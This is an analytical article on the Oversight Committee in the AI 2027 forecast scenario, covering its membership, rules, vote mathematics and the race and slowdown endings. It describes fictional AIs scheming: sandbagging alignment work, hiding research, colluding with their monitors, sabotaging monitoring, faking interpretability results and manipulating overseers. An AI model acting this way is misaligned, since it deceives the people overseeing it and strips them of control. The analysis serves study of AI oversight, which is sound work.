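# The Oversight Committee in the AI 2027 scenario

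## The AI 2027 scenario and the events that produce the committee

The Oversight Committee is a fictional body in *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote as a month-by month story about the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The committee appears in October 2027. Its members are leaders of the top American AI company and US government officials, and they vote on whether the company should keep using an AI that may be working against it. The story has two endings, depending on the vote. In the race ending, the company keeps using the AI, and in 2030 its AI kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the company takes a few months to build a safer AI, and the committee ends up with power over humanity's future.

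### Authors and purpose

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario on its website in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His shorter AI forecast from 2021 foresaw US export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. He wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them readable. In a podcast interview, AXRP's episode *50* (2026), Lifland said that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 and that Larsen joined around the middle of that year. He said the two of them and Kokotajlo worked on every part of the story, while Dean handled the forecasts of computing power and security.

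The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started over. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. The authors say they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation".

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, because it followed from what they found most plausible. They then went back to the committee's vote and worked out what would most likely leave humans in control from there. Lifland told AXRP that a single ending might have made the team look surer of disaster than it was. He also said they tried for some time to write a slowdown that would end well even if two or three months were not enough to make the AI safe, but could not produce one that seemed realistic. The good ending therefore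 depends on some luck in making the AI safe within that time.

The authors think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they reject many of the other decisions in both branches. They want something quite different in reality. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then pushing hard for an international agreement. The committee is a prediction about what a government under pressure would set up, and nobody on the team has offered it as a design.

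Lifland said the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large questions, including misalignment and government involvement, and then filled in details that it knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the story assigns to its AI. The committee's legal form looks like another such detail. It rests on a defense contract, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that they are "not at all confident" in that type of contract and chose it to be concrete. The actual forecast is therefore that Washington takes a formal share in running the leading company, and the committee is one form this could take.

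### The dates, and how they have moved

Many readers took the title to mean that the authors expected superhuman AI in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to the website clarifying that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, when they published. Their medians, the dates by which they thought superhuman AI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median was about 2027 when the writing began but had moved later by publication. In his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast.

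The team has revised its dates several times since. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure the two later raised to about 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. Full coding automation here means that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again in August. It also counted one prediction as a miss so far, because the team had seen no sign that China's leaders had begun merging the country's AI projects, which the scenario had them doing by mid-2026. China's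 models did seem to trail America's by roughly six months, as predicted.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision on November 10, 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup. The forecasters calculated that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

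Others find this too fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence bears only on the automation of AI research, not on whether an automated researcher would soon produce an AI better than experts at everything else. His objection matters more for the story's two endings than for the vote, because the committee votes on a superhuman AI researcher that is not yet a superintelligence. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, but the committee is voting on whether to do so.

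### OpenBrain and its AIs

In AI 2027, the leading American AI developer is OpenBrain and its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. Both are fictional, to avoid singling out a real company. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and uses each model to help build the next. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each copy is better at AI research than any person. Together they make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, and the company's human staff can barely follow.

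OpenBrain has a written document called the Spec that sets out goals, rules and principles for its models, such as assisting the user and not breaking the law. Engineers cannot program the Spec directly into a model, because a modern AI is a very large neural network that learns its behavior from training. The company can train a model to follow the Spec but has no conclusive way to check whether the training worked. Its tools for examining a model's internals are still crude, so it relies heavily on watching what the model does. A model that has internalized the Spec pursues the Spec's goals and follows its rules in all circumstances, while a misaligned model has other goals and may follow the rules only as long as doing so serves those goals.

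Agent-4 is misaligned because of how it was trained. Most of its training rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it also rewarded answers that merely looked honest. Agent-4 ended up with a drive to succeed at tasks and advance AI research, and it treats the rest of the Spec much as a profit-minded executive treats regulation. Agent-3, the previous model, also bent the truth to look good, but unlike Agent-4, it did not plot against OpenBrain. OpenBrain expects Agent-4 to design a successor, Agent-5, that will follow the Spec, but Agent-4 intends to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead.

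### Washington moves closer

In late 2026 the Department of Defense begins to hire OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research under an other transaction agreement (OTA), a flexible federal contract outside the ordinary procurement rules. In January 2027 OpenBrain is still training Agent-2, which it updates every day, and decides not to release it for now. Only a closed group knows what the model can do. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this group as 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 officials, 15 of them from the White House.

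In February the company presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. In AI 2027's account, it does so because only the executive branch can still stop it, as Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. Officials care most about hacking, because Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers and thousands of copies can work at once. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but the President's advisers, who come from the tech industry, talk him out of it, and he settles for stricter security terms in the defense contract.

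Those terms come too late to stop Chinese spies from copying Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The theft lets DeepCent close much of the gap, and from then on the fear of losing a race influences every decision about OpenBrain. The White House places military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team and authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.

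By May, the same contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect politics, and AI safety sympathizers, the last group because it fears they might become whistleblowers. In July, the American companies trailing OpenBrain lobby for rules to slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the President's backing.

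By August officials can see that AIs are doing most of the AI research, and the mood among those in the know resembles the worst of the Cold War. The President himself wonders whether the AIs are flattering him the way people do. OpenBrain assures him that they are fully obedient. His administration wiretaps the company's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy, and draws up plans for several emergencies:

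- If America's lead is in danger, the government could use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the President direct private industry for national defense, to hand rival companies' datacenters to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20 to 50 percent, against DeepCent's 10. A footnote concedes that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the other companies' chief executives resisted.
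- As a last resort, the Pentagon prepares strikes on Chinese datacenters.
- A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. Nobody has a good answer, but the government and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for datacenters.
- Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty for AI. Most officials would rather lengthen the American lead, and Chinese approaches come to nothing.

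All of these steps involve the executive branch, and most protect OpenBrain's lead or its secrets. Before October, no official helps manage the company or has a say in whether it keeps using a given model.

### The case against Agent-4

The evidence comes in September, mostly from Agent-3, which OpenBrain uses to test and monitor its successor, Agent-4. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some tasks in alignment research, the work of making AIs follow their developers' intentions. The noise does not improve performance on most other tasks. This suggests that Agent-4 was deliberately doing the alignment tasks badly and that the noise disrupted this effort. Probes that scan the model's internal activity for signs of particular thoughts also keep registering deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 has to think about both when it does safety research, but the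 probes also fire during other work.

OpenBrain's researchers also have evidence from experiments on models they deliberately misaligned. These experiments suggest that if Agent-4 were scheming, the company's methods could not reliably detect it or train it away, but they do not show that Agent-4 is scheming. The probes are known for false alarms. Less worried colleagues add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm, because Agent-3 watches it inside secure datacenters. However, Agent-4 is far cleverer than its monitors and runs much of the company's cybersecurity. In its short summary, the AI Futures Project calls the evidence "speculative but frightening".

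The alignment researchers set out their concerns in an internal memo. They want to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. Management listens but is unwilling to stop on circumstantial evidence while a rival company, DeepCent, is two months behind and still going.

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they find it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming, since Agent-4 is already somewhat superhuman at the relevant work and a real company might not look as hard as the one in the scenario. If nobody caught it, there would be no memo, and the committee would have nothing to vote on.

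### The leak and the White House's response

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public first hears of Agent-4 from the newspaper's story, which reports the warning signs along with test results on the model's skill at persuasion, knowledge of bioweapons and ability to do most white-collar jobs. People already disliked OpenBrain, and the backlash is severe. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify the backlash. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, and many legislators, especially in the opposition, say stopping AI is their top priority.

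The United States had given its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3 in August, and they are angry to learn that the model was already obsolete. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI. They hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The White House was already nervous before the leak, after a year in which AI repeatedly exceeded its expectations. It now wants tighter control for three reasons. It fears that Agent-4 is misaligned. It also fears that OpenBrain has become too powerful, and that a private company controlling such AI may have aims that diverge from the country's. Finally, it worries about jobs because AI does a quarter of the remote work that existed in 2024, although unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year and remains within its historic range.

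The administration responds by amending the 2026 defense contract so that government officials join OpenBrain's leaders on a joint management committee. OpenBrain signs because it wants to stay on good terms with the President. Of the three worries, the change best addresses the one about private power, because it gives the government a direct say inside the company. It does not obviously help people who lose their jobs. Whether it helps with misalignment depends on how the new members interpret the evidence in the memo, and most of the people who can explain that evidence to them work for OpenBrain.

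## Who sits on the committee and what it may decide

### The October committee

The Oversight Committee is part of OpenBrain's management. In October 2027, the amended defense contract puts "several government employees" on it alongside the company's leaders. AI 2027 doesn't give their names, ranks or agencies. The vote on Agent-4 is 6–4 in both endings, so the committee has ten voting members if nobody abstained or was absent.

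Few people know enough about OpenBrain's models to be obvious candidates for the committee. The closed group that knew what Agent-2 could do included ten executives and ten alignment researchers from OpenBrain. It also included ten officials each from the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the federal cybersecurity agency, five from the US AI Safety Institute, and others from the White House. Concerned researchers brief the committee in October, but nothing in the story suggests that any of them has a seat.

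"Several" officials on a committee of ten probably means three to five. With three or four officials, the company's leaders have a majority and win any vote they agree on. With five, each side needs at least one vote from the other to win. The officials can therefore stop OpenBrain only if at least one of its own leaders votes with them, which must be what happens in the slowdown ending.

The White House considers going further and replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs down after intense employee protests. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that if AI moves this fast, its safety will depend on the company's leadership, its alignment team and its ordinary employees, who can revolt if the company acts irresponsibly. The protests show that employees have this power, although here they use it to keep their chief executive in place. Alexander adds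 that national security officials could also object, but he doubts that they would. If he is right, giving officials a few seats makes OpenBrain more answerable to the White House but not much more cautious. The administration nevertheless tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control and that the government has now established oversight.

In the full text, the committee votes on whether to race or slow down. In the AI Futures Project's short summary, OpenBrain decides, and the people making the choice are the company and senior Department of Defense officials, who would lose a lot of power by slowing down. The two versions are compatible if most of the committee's officials come from the Pentagon, which is plausible because the contract is with the Pentagon. Officials from the AI Safety Institute would have less to lose from a slowdown, and replacing two members could reverse a 6–4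 vote.

AI 2027 never lists the October committee's powers, and the committee's only recorded decision is the one on Agent-4. Other people seem to make several of the big decisions that follow, although the term "joint management committee" suggests broad authority. In the slowdown ending, the researchers eventually find proof that Agent-4 has been lying, which, according to a footnote, is enough to convince OpenBrain's leadership to shut it down. In the race ending, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy, to the committee's delight. When China offers major concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders talk the President out of accepting.

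### The merger and the larger committee

In the race ending, the story mentions no change in the committee's membership. In the slowdown ending, the committee grows within weeks because OpenBrain is losing its lead. OpenBrain spends October building Safer-1, which makes AI research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, while DeepCent has not slowed down.

The President turns to the August contingency plan for using the DPA. He first negotiates with the rival companies' chief executives so that they will not fight it. They want to keep their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. They agree to support a "soft nationalization" of their companies in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

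The President then uses the DPA to effectively shut down the advanced AI projects of the five companies closest behind OpenBrain. The companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and much of their staff moves there. Their leaders accept token payments, though they could have held out for enormous ones. It is doubtful that the DPA permits such a deal, but in the story nobody with a reason to challenge it in court does so.

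OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises to 50 percent, as planned, out of the 70 percent that the United States has. The other 20 percent is spread across small clusters, needed for critical uses, or too hard to secure. OpenBrain remains a company, worth $10 trillion by February 2028. This fits Alexander's expectation in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the government will come to treat AI companies more like uranium miners, without fully nationalizing them.

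The merger also removes the last American competitors, which the AI Futures Project imagined as three to nine months behind OpenBrain. S.K., a commenter on *se gyges response to ai 2027*, cited the merger when discussing rivalry between American AI companies, and said this rivalry is friendlier because their workers exchange insights. But the executives in the story are not especially friendly, since they lobby in July for rules to slow OpenBrain down and join it in November on terms that preserve their own influence.

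The new committee has five to ten technology executives, drawn from OpenBrain and the merged companies, and five to ten government officials, including the President. With only five executives, at least one of the six companies has no seat. With ten, OpenBrain could take five seats and still leave one for each former rival. The ranges also allow either side to outnumber the other by two to one, although AI 2027 describes power as balanced between them.

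The President is a member of the committee, but he also oversees the new leadership structure it belongs to and can dismiss most senior officials in the executive branch. The other officials may therefore find it hard to vote against him. By September 2028 the committee includes several of his allies and few supporters of the opposition's candidate.

### Powers over the AIs

People who have thought less about superintelligence come out of the shakeup with titles and privileges that will matter less in a few months, when the AIs are smarter. By then the main question will be whom the AIs obey. The Spec is vague about this in November 2027, but it seems to put OpenBrain's leadership at the top of the chain of command. A few people in the new structure are fantasizing about taking over the world, and others fear that someone will try. The committee responds with four rules that restrain its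 own members as much as the AIs.

Any change to the Spec now needs sign-off from the full committee. The rule is meant to stop a small group, such as a few executives and security staff, from secretly adding instructions that make the AIs loyal to them. However, it covers only the Spec, so someone could still tamper with the AIs' training.

The committee partly closes this gap by stressing in the Spec that AIs should not help with unapproved attempts to change future AIs' goals. By this time, AIs do all of the coding and most of the thinking in OpenBrain's research, so a person would struggle to tamper with a new model without their help. AI 2027 does not specify who can approve such a change, but the full committee is the natural candidate.

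A rule in the Spec works only if the AI follows the Spec, and Safer-1 is still misaligned. At first, OpenBrain relies on Safer-1 reasoning in English, which lets people read its thoughts and notice any substantial plotting. Readable reasoning also makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. Safer-2, ready by January 2028, is the first model in the line that has the intended goals. Safer-3 arrives a month later. People can no longer follow its reasoning directly, so they rely on Safer-2 to check it.

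The committee also ranks the orders people give to the AIs. An order the committee has formally approved overrides one from an individual project leader, which in turn overrides one from anyone else in the project. No chief executive acting alone can override the committee, and neither can the President if he counts as a project leader. AI 2027 does not explain what an AI should do when two project leaders give it conflicting orders.

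AI 2027 leaves "formally approved" undefined. The committee decides other matters by vote, so a simple majority may be enough for approval. If it is, a majority that cannot get the Spec changed can still direct the AIs to do anything the existing Spec allows. How much this matters depends on how many uses of power the Spec prohibits, and the story describes very few prohibited uses.

Some decisions remain outside the committee's control. In February 2028 the President consults the committee and his own advisers about China, then chooses to race for outright victory. In July the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1, which will enforce their treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. This places the treaty above the committee in the chain of command. It also greatly changes the goals of future AIs, yet in the story Safer-4 reports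 on the negotiations to the White House, and there is no mention of the committee signing off.

### The shared logs

The remaining rule lets every member, along with the members' staff and AI assistants, read the logs of all interactions with the models. It is meant to prevent members from using superintelligent AI to plot against each other, since anyone who tried would have to assume that the others would find out.

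The rule matters in March 2028, as the presidential election approaches. Safer-3 could be the best campaign adviser in the world, and the members support different candidates. Because of the logs, none of them can secretly ask it for campaign advice, so the committee has to argue openly about whether to allow it. Some members want the sitting government to be able to ask which policies people want. Others reply that the same argument applies to rival candidates. The committee agrees to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might blow the whistle.

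Among other gaps, the shared logs exclude consumer data to protect privacy. AI 2027 argues in a footnote that this is harmless because consumers do not yet have access to the most powerful models. This reason is weaker after May 2028, when OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 that is still superhuman. A committee member could then use the public product without the conversation appearing in the logs, unless the committee had changed the rule.

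Another problem is that the members and their staff can read only a tiny part of the logs. By February 2028, OpenBrain is running 400,000 copies of Safer-3 at 75 times human thinking speed, equivalent to 30 million people thinking around the clock. The members therefore have to let AI assistants search the logs for them. If those assistants share a hidden loyalty with the models they are checking, the search will find nothing. The logs therefore protect well against a member who misuses an honest AI, but much less against someone who has already corrupted the AIs.

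Under this rule, nobody outside the committee and its staff can read the logs. Congress, the courts and the press would learn of a plot only if someone inside told them.

### Unanimity or a vote of the whole body

"Sign-off from the full Oversight Committee" can mean that every member must agree, or that the whole committee must vote, rather than a subcommittee or only the members present. The wording slightly favors unanimity, because people sign off individually, but the committee settles its other disputes by voting, including the one over Agent-4.

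If each member consents to a proposed change with probability *p*, independently of the others, a committee of *n* members that requires unanimity passes the change with probability *pⁿ*. A sensible correction that each member supports with probability 0.95 would pass about 60 percent of the time with 10 members (0.95¹⁰) and about 36 percent of the time with 20 (0.95²⁰). A majority vote would pass the same correction almost every time.

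The table also includes a more divisive proposal, which each member supports with probability 0.7. A majority here means at least 6 votes out of 10, or 11 out of 20.

| Chance that each member consents | Unanimity, 10 members | Unanimity, 20 members | Majority, 10 members | Majority, 20 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 36% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 0.1% | 85% | 95% |

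Unanimity gives every member a veto, so a single opponent can block a proposal to make the AIs favor the President or one of the companies. Under majority rule, the faction behind it needs only 6 votes out of 10. Members who distrust each other this much have a strong reason to insist on unanimity. Enlarging the committee strengthens this protection under unanimity but makes such a proposal more likely to pass under majority rule.

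The same veto blocks useful changes, so unanimity favors whatever the Spec contained when the rule took effect. If researchers find that a passage in the Spec leads to dangerous behavior, one stubborn or absent member can delay the correction while the AIs keep working at many times human speed. A member can also demand a favor in exchange for a vote. In March 2028 the committee discusses whether to rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests equally, and whether it needs safeguards against its own desire for power. Under unanimity, any member who benefits from the existing arrangement could block both.

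Real members would not decide independently. If ten officials always followed the President, a committee of 20 would behave like one of 11, and the chance of passing the sensible correction would rise from 36 to 57 percent. A harmful change would also be more likely to pass. Shared advice has a similar effect. OpenBrain's chief executive consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and the President consults it on geopolitics. If all the members asked the same AI about a change to the Spec, their 20 signatures might reflect a single judgment from one of the systems the Spec is supposed to govern.

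### Rules the authors leave unwritten

The scenario is a story and has no reason to include a full set of bylaws. Still, some of the missing rules would affect who holds power:

- **Chair.** Nobody is identified as chair. A chair could decide which proposals reach a vote, and when.
- **Split of seats.** The authors give ranges for the two sides but no exact numbers, and no rule for dividing the executives' seats among the six companies.
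- **Ties.** A committee of 10 or 20 can split evenly. In the slowdown ending, one switched vote in October would have produced a 5–5 tie. OpenBrain would then presumably have kept using Agent-4, since no decision to stop would have passed.
- **Quorum.** Without a minimum attendance, a few members could meet while their opponents were away and formally approve an order to the AIs.
- **Removal and terms.** The President can dismiss officials, but it is unclear who can remove an executive. The Vice President wins the 2028 election, and the story does not explain whether the outgoing President gives up his seat.
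- **Minutes.** The logs cover conversations with AIs. No rule requires a record of what members say to each other or how each of them votes.

Another proposal, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), covers a single national effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The project's board would have to approve firm limits on the authority of AI systems, and oversight would become stricter as AI sped up research. A specialized division would prepare detailed responses to emergencies, including a power grab inside the project. The scenario's Oversight Committee has rules about who may command the AIs and change their goals, but no limit on how much authority it may hand over to them. It also has no plan for what to do if someone discovers from the logs that a member is plotting.

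## The vote to race or slow down, and the evidence behind it

### The case on each side

The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The company would have to go back to Agent-3 and give up most of the research speed that put it ahead. Both sides brief the committee in October.

The researchers argue that everything is moving too fast, with years of progress happening in weeks. They say that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that the whole project depends on it, and that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it.

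In the scenario, less concerned researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They warn that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably require physical attacks, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme and unlikely.

Neither side disputes that DeepCent is close behind or that Agent-4 might be misaligned. They disagree about which risk to take while the evidence is unclear, and the executives treat that uncertainty as a reason to continue. This argument is weak because the researchers' experiments suggest that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect scheming. The evidence would probably be inconclusive even if Agent-4 were scheming, so waiting for proof would in practice mean continuing.

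OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise in which Agent-4 would get more safety training and more sophisticated monitoring while OpenBrain proceeds at almost full speed. A hesitant member could vote for this and feel that the committee had responded to the warning, while giving up very little speed.

The compromise works best if the researchers are wrong and Agent-4 merely has a bad habit, such as exaggerating its results. More training may then fix the habit, and better monitoring would show whether it had. If Agent-4 is scheming, the same training may only teach it to hide the signs. The test results would improve in both cases, and the committee would lose the warning signs that led it to meet.

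### The vote to continue

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain officially says it is adding safeguards to make its AI both more capable and more trustworthy. In practice, it changes a passage in the Spec, does a little retraining with a new technique and makes a few other quick fixes. The warning signs go away, and the leadership is easily convinced that the danger has gone too.

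The safety team keeps looking for ways to catch misalignment or to test whether the fixes worked. It has about ten alignment researchers and many copies of Agent-3, against 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at 60 times human speed. Agent-3 can code an experiment quickly, but the researchers can't trust it to tell a good solution from one that only looks good. They have to make those judgments themselves, which slows all of the team's work.

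Agent-4 continues more cautiously. The weaker AIs can read most of its research, understand some of it and flag some of Agent-4's lies. When people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 says the work is too complicated for humans and then gives needlessly confusing answers. The excuse is plausible because it is true of some of the work. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores as it did the earlier ones.

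### The vote to slow down

In the slowdown ending, the Committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess because of public pressure and its members' own fears. The faction that wants to race is still strong, so OpenBrain locks the memory bank that Agent-4's copies share instead of shutting Agent-4 down immediately. Half a million copies, which had been exchanging thoughts directly, now have to send each other English messages on Slack.

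This makes it hard for the copies of Agent-4 to coordinate and leaves them stuck with lies they told earlier, so many have to invent new lies to protect the old ones. The alignment team finds the lies using weaker models, which are fast enough to read every message, and then trains an AI lie detector on what it finds. AI companies already had lie detectors but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms.

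OpenBrain also vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project, which quintuples its expertise and reduces groupthink. The enlarged team reviews Agent-4's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. It isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each the same questions about its past work.

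The isolated copies can't talk to each other, but they still settle on the same simple story, that the techniques are too complicated for humans to understand. The researchers, who are experts in the subject, keep asking about the details. The copies are lying, so each has to make up its own details, and their answers contradict each other. With the lie detector's help, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and hidden its results, which it planned to use to make its successor loyal to itself.

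The evidence convinces OpenBrain's leadership to shut Agent-4 down, although the AI Futures Project thinks much less evidence would convince most people. According to a footnote, OpenBrain still uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1 because unassisted humans could hardly keep up, and the company believes it can keep Agent-4 under control.

The exposure and the building of Safer-1 are both over by about the end of October. The full slowdown uses up OpenBrain's lead, and by December DeepCent's AIs are about as capable as OpenBrain's. But the test that settled the question took only a few weeks, less than OpenBrain's two-month lead. The committee could therefore have voted to lock the memory bank, question the copies and meet again in three weeks. Nobody in the story proposes this, and the chief executive's compromise includes nothing like it.

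### How much a 6–4 vote proves

Two members would have to switch sides to reverse a 6–4 vote. If only one switched, the committee would tie, and without a rule for ties the outcome could depend on how the motion was worded. In the race ending, the committee votes "to continue internal use of Agent-4", and a tie would defeat that motion. In the slowdown ending, it votes to slow down, so a tie would leave Agent-4 running.

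A committee has an advantage over a single judge if its members think independently. The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is right more often than wrong, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority. Suppose that each of ten members independently has a 60 percent chance of being right about Agent-4. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(10, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ

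where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of ten. Adding up the cases from six to ten gives a right majority 63 percent of the time. The committee ties 20 percent of the time and reaches a wrong majority 17 percent of the time.

The members have no such advantage if they all believe the same report. If that report is right 60 percent of the time, so is the committee, whether it has ten members or a thousand. On a committee of ten, the report only has to convince six members, because the other four can't change the result. The table also shows what happens if two independent reports each convince five members.

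| Source of the members' views, each right 60% of the time | Right majority | Tie | Wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgments | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| Two independent reports, each convincing five members | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| One report that convinces at least six members | 60% | 0% | 40% |

The rule for ties matters a great deal. If a coin toss settled them, ten independent members would be right 73 percent of the time. If a tie left Agent-4 running and Agent-4 were misaligned, they would stop it 63 percent of the time, only slightly more often than one member deciding alone.

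A narrow vote is also weak evidence that the majority is right. Suppose both answers looked equally likely beforehand and each member independently had a 60 percent chance of being right. In a 6–4 vote, four votes on each side cancel out, leaving two extra votes for the majority. Each multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the odds become 2.25 to 1. That is a 69 percent chance of being right, which leaves almost one chance in three that the committee chose wrongly.

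Even 69 percent is too high, because the ten members all heard the same two briefings. Their split may reflect what they already believed or wanted more than the facts about Agent-4. Similarly, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that, in his experience, how worried people are about misalignment depends very heavily on their prior beliefs.

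### How the committee loses its own view

In October the committee at least hears from people who disagree with each other. In the race ending, this changes in November, when OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally after some debate about whether the company can control it.

Three older models nominally monitor Agent-5. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete, and Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 is also cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4, and the company finds it hard to justify paying more for a dumber monitor, so Agent-2, the weakest of the three, does most of the monitoring. Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system and is trying to sabotage it. People can still read all of the code, but they can't understand it.

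Agent-5 has access to the company's Slack messages and email, and it becomes better at office politics than any group of humans. It learns what evidence would make the committee slow down sharply and makes sure none appears. It also learns what would make the committee trust it with more responsibility, and supplies this quickly and in polished form. This is fairly easy because the committee has already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is close behind.

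The AI Futures Project gives one example of the false evidence. Agent-5 builds an interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. Because the tool passes the usual checks, people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much damage such a tool does. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Agent-5 is misaligned. An honest tool might clear 90 percent of safe AIs and mistakenly clear 20 percent of misaligned ones. After an all-clear, the chance that Agent-5 is misaligned falls to

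(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 9 percent.

Agent-5's tool would give the all-clear whether or not the system was safe, so the result leaves the risk at 30 percent. The committee believes the tool is honest and puts the risk at 9 percent. More reports from the same tool would make the committee more confident but give it no new information about the risk.

The AI Futures Project writes in an appendix that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and persuasion as a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 has an advantage largely because it is the committee's main source of information on a subject about which the members want good news.

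By December, Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost everyone with access does so for hours a day. Within months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and losing it would feel to them like losing their laptop and their best friend. AI 2027 calls December 2027 probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The committee could in principle have changed its mind at any time after the October vote, but in practice it had about two months, and during the second month Agent-5 was choosing what information the committee saw.

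### Safety cases written by AIs

In the slowdown ending, people also come to rely on evidence that AIs have written. By April 2028, almost a million AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed, and OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is far smarter than any person in every field. AIs wrote most of its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and most of the tests. The safety case seems sound, and the tests suggest that OpenBrain's methods would catch a scheming AI.

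The human researchers disagree about whether to believe it. If they made a mistake earlier and Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it is too late. Some beg for more time, but DeepCent is close and OpenBrain goes ahead. This is the same argument as in October, but this time the side that wants to continue wins in the good ending too.

The endings differ in whether the AIs that produced the evidence could be trusted. In the slowdown ending, people read the AIs' thoughts to find a training method that worked. That method produced Safer-2, which checked Safer-3, and Safer-3 then designed Safer-4. In the race ending, an AI suspected of scheming designed Agent-5, and nobody had a trustworthy model to check it with.

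Alignment in a chain of this kind depends on every step. If Safer-2 had a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and each of the next two models had a 90 percent chance of inheriting its predecessor's goals, Safer-4 would have a 73 percent chance of inheriting aligned goals (0.9³). The two endings might look much the same to the committee, because in both its members have an impressive safety case, good test results and a rival close behind them.

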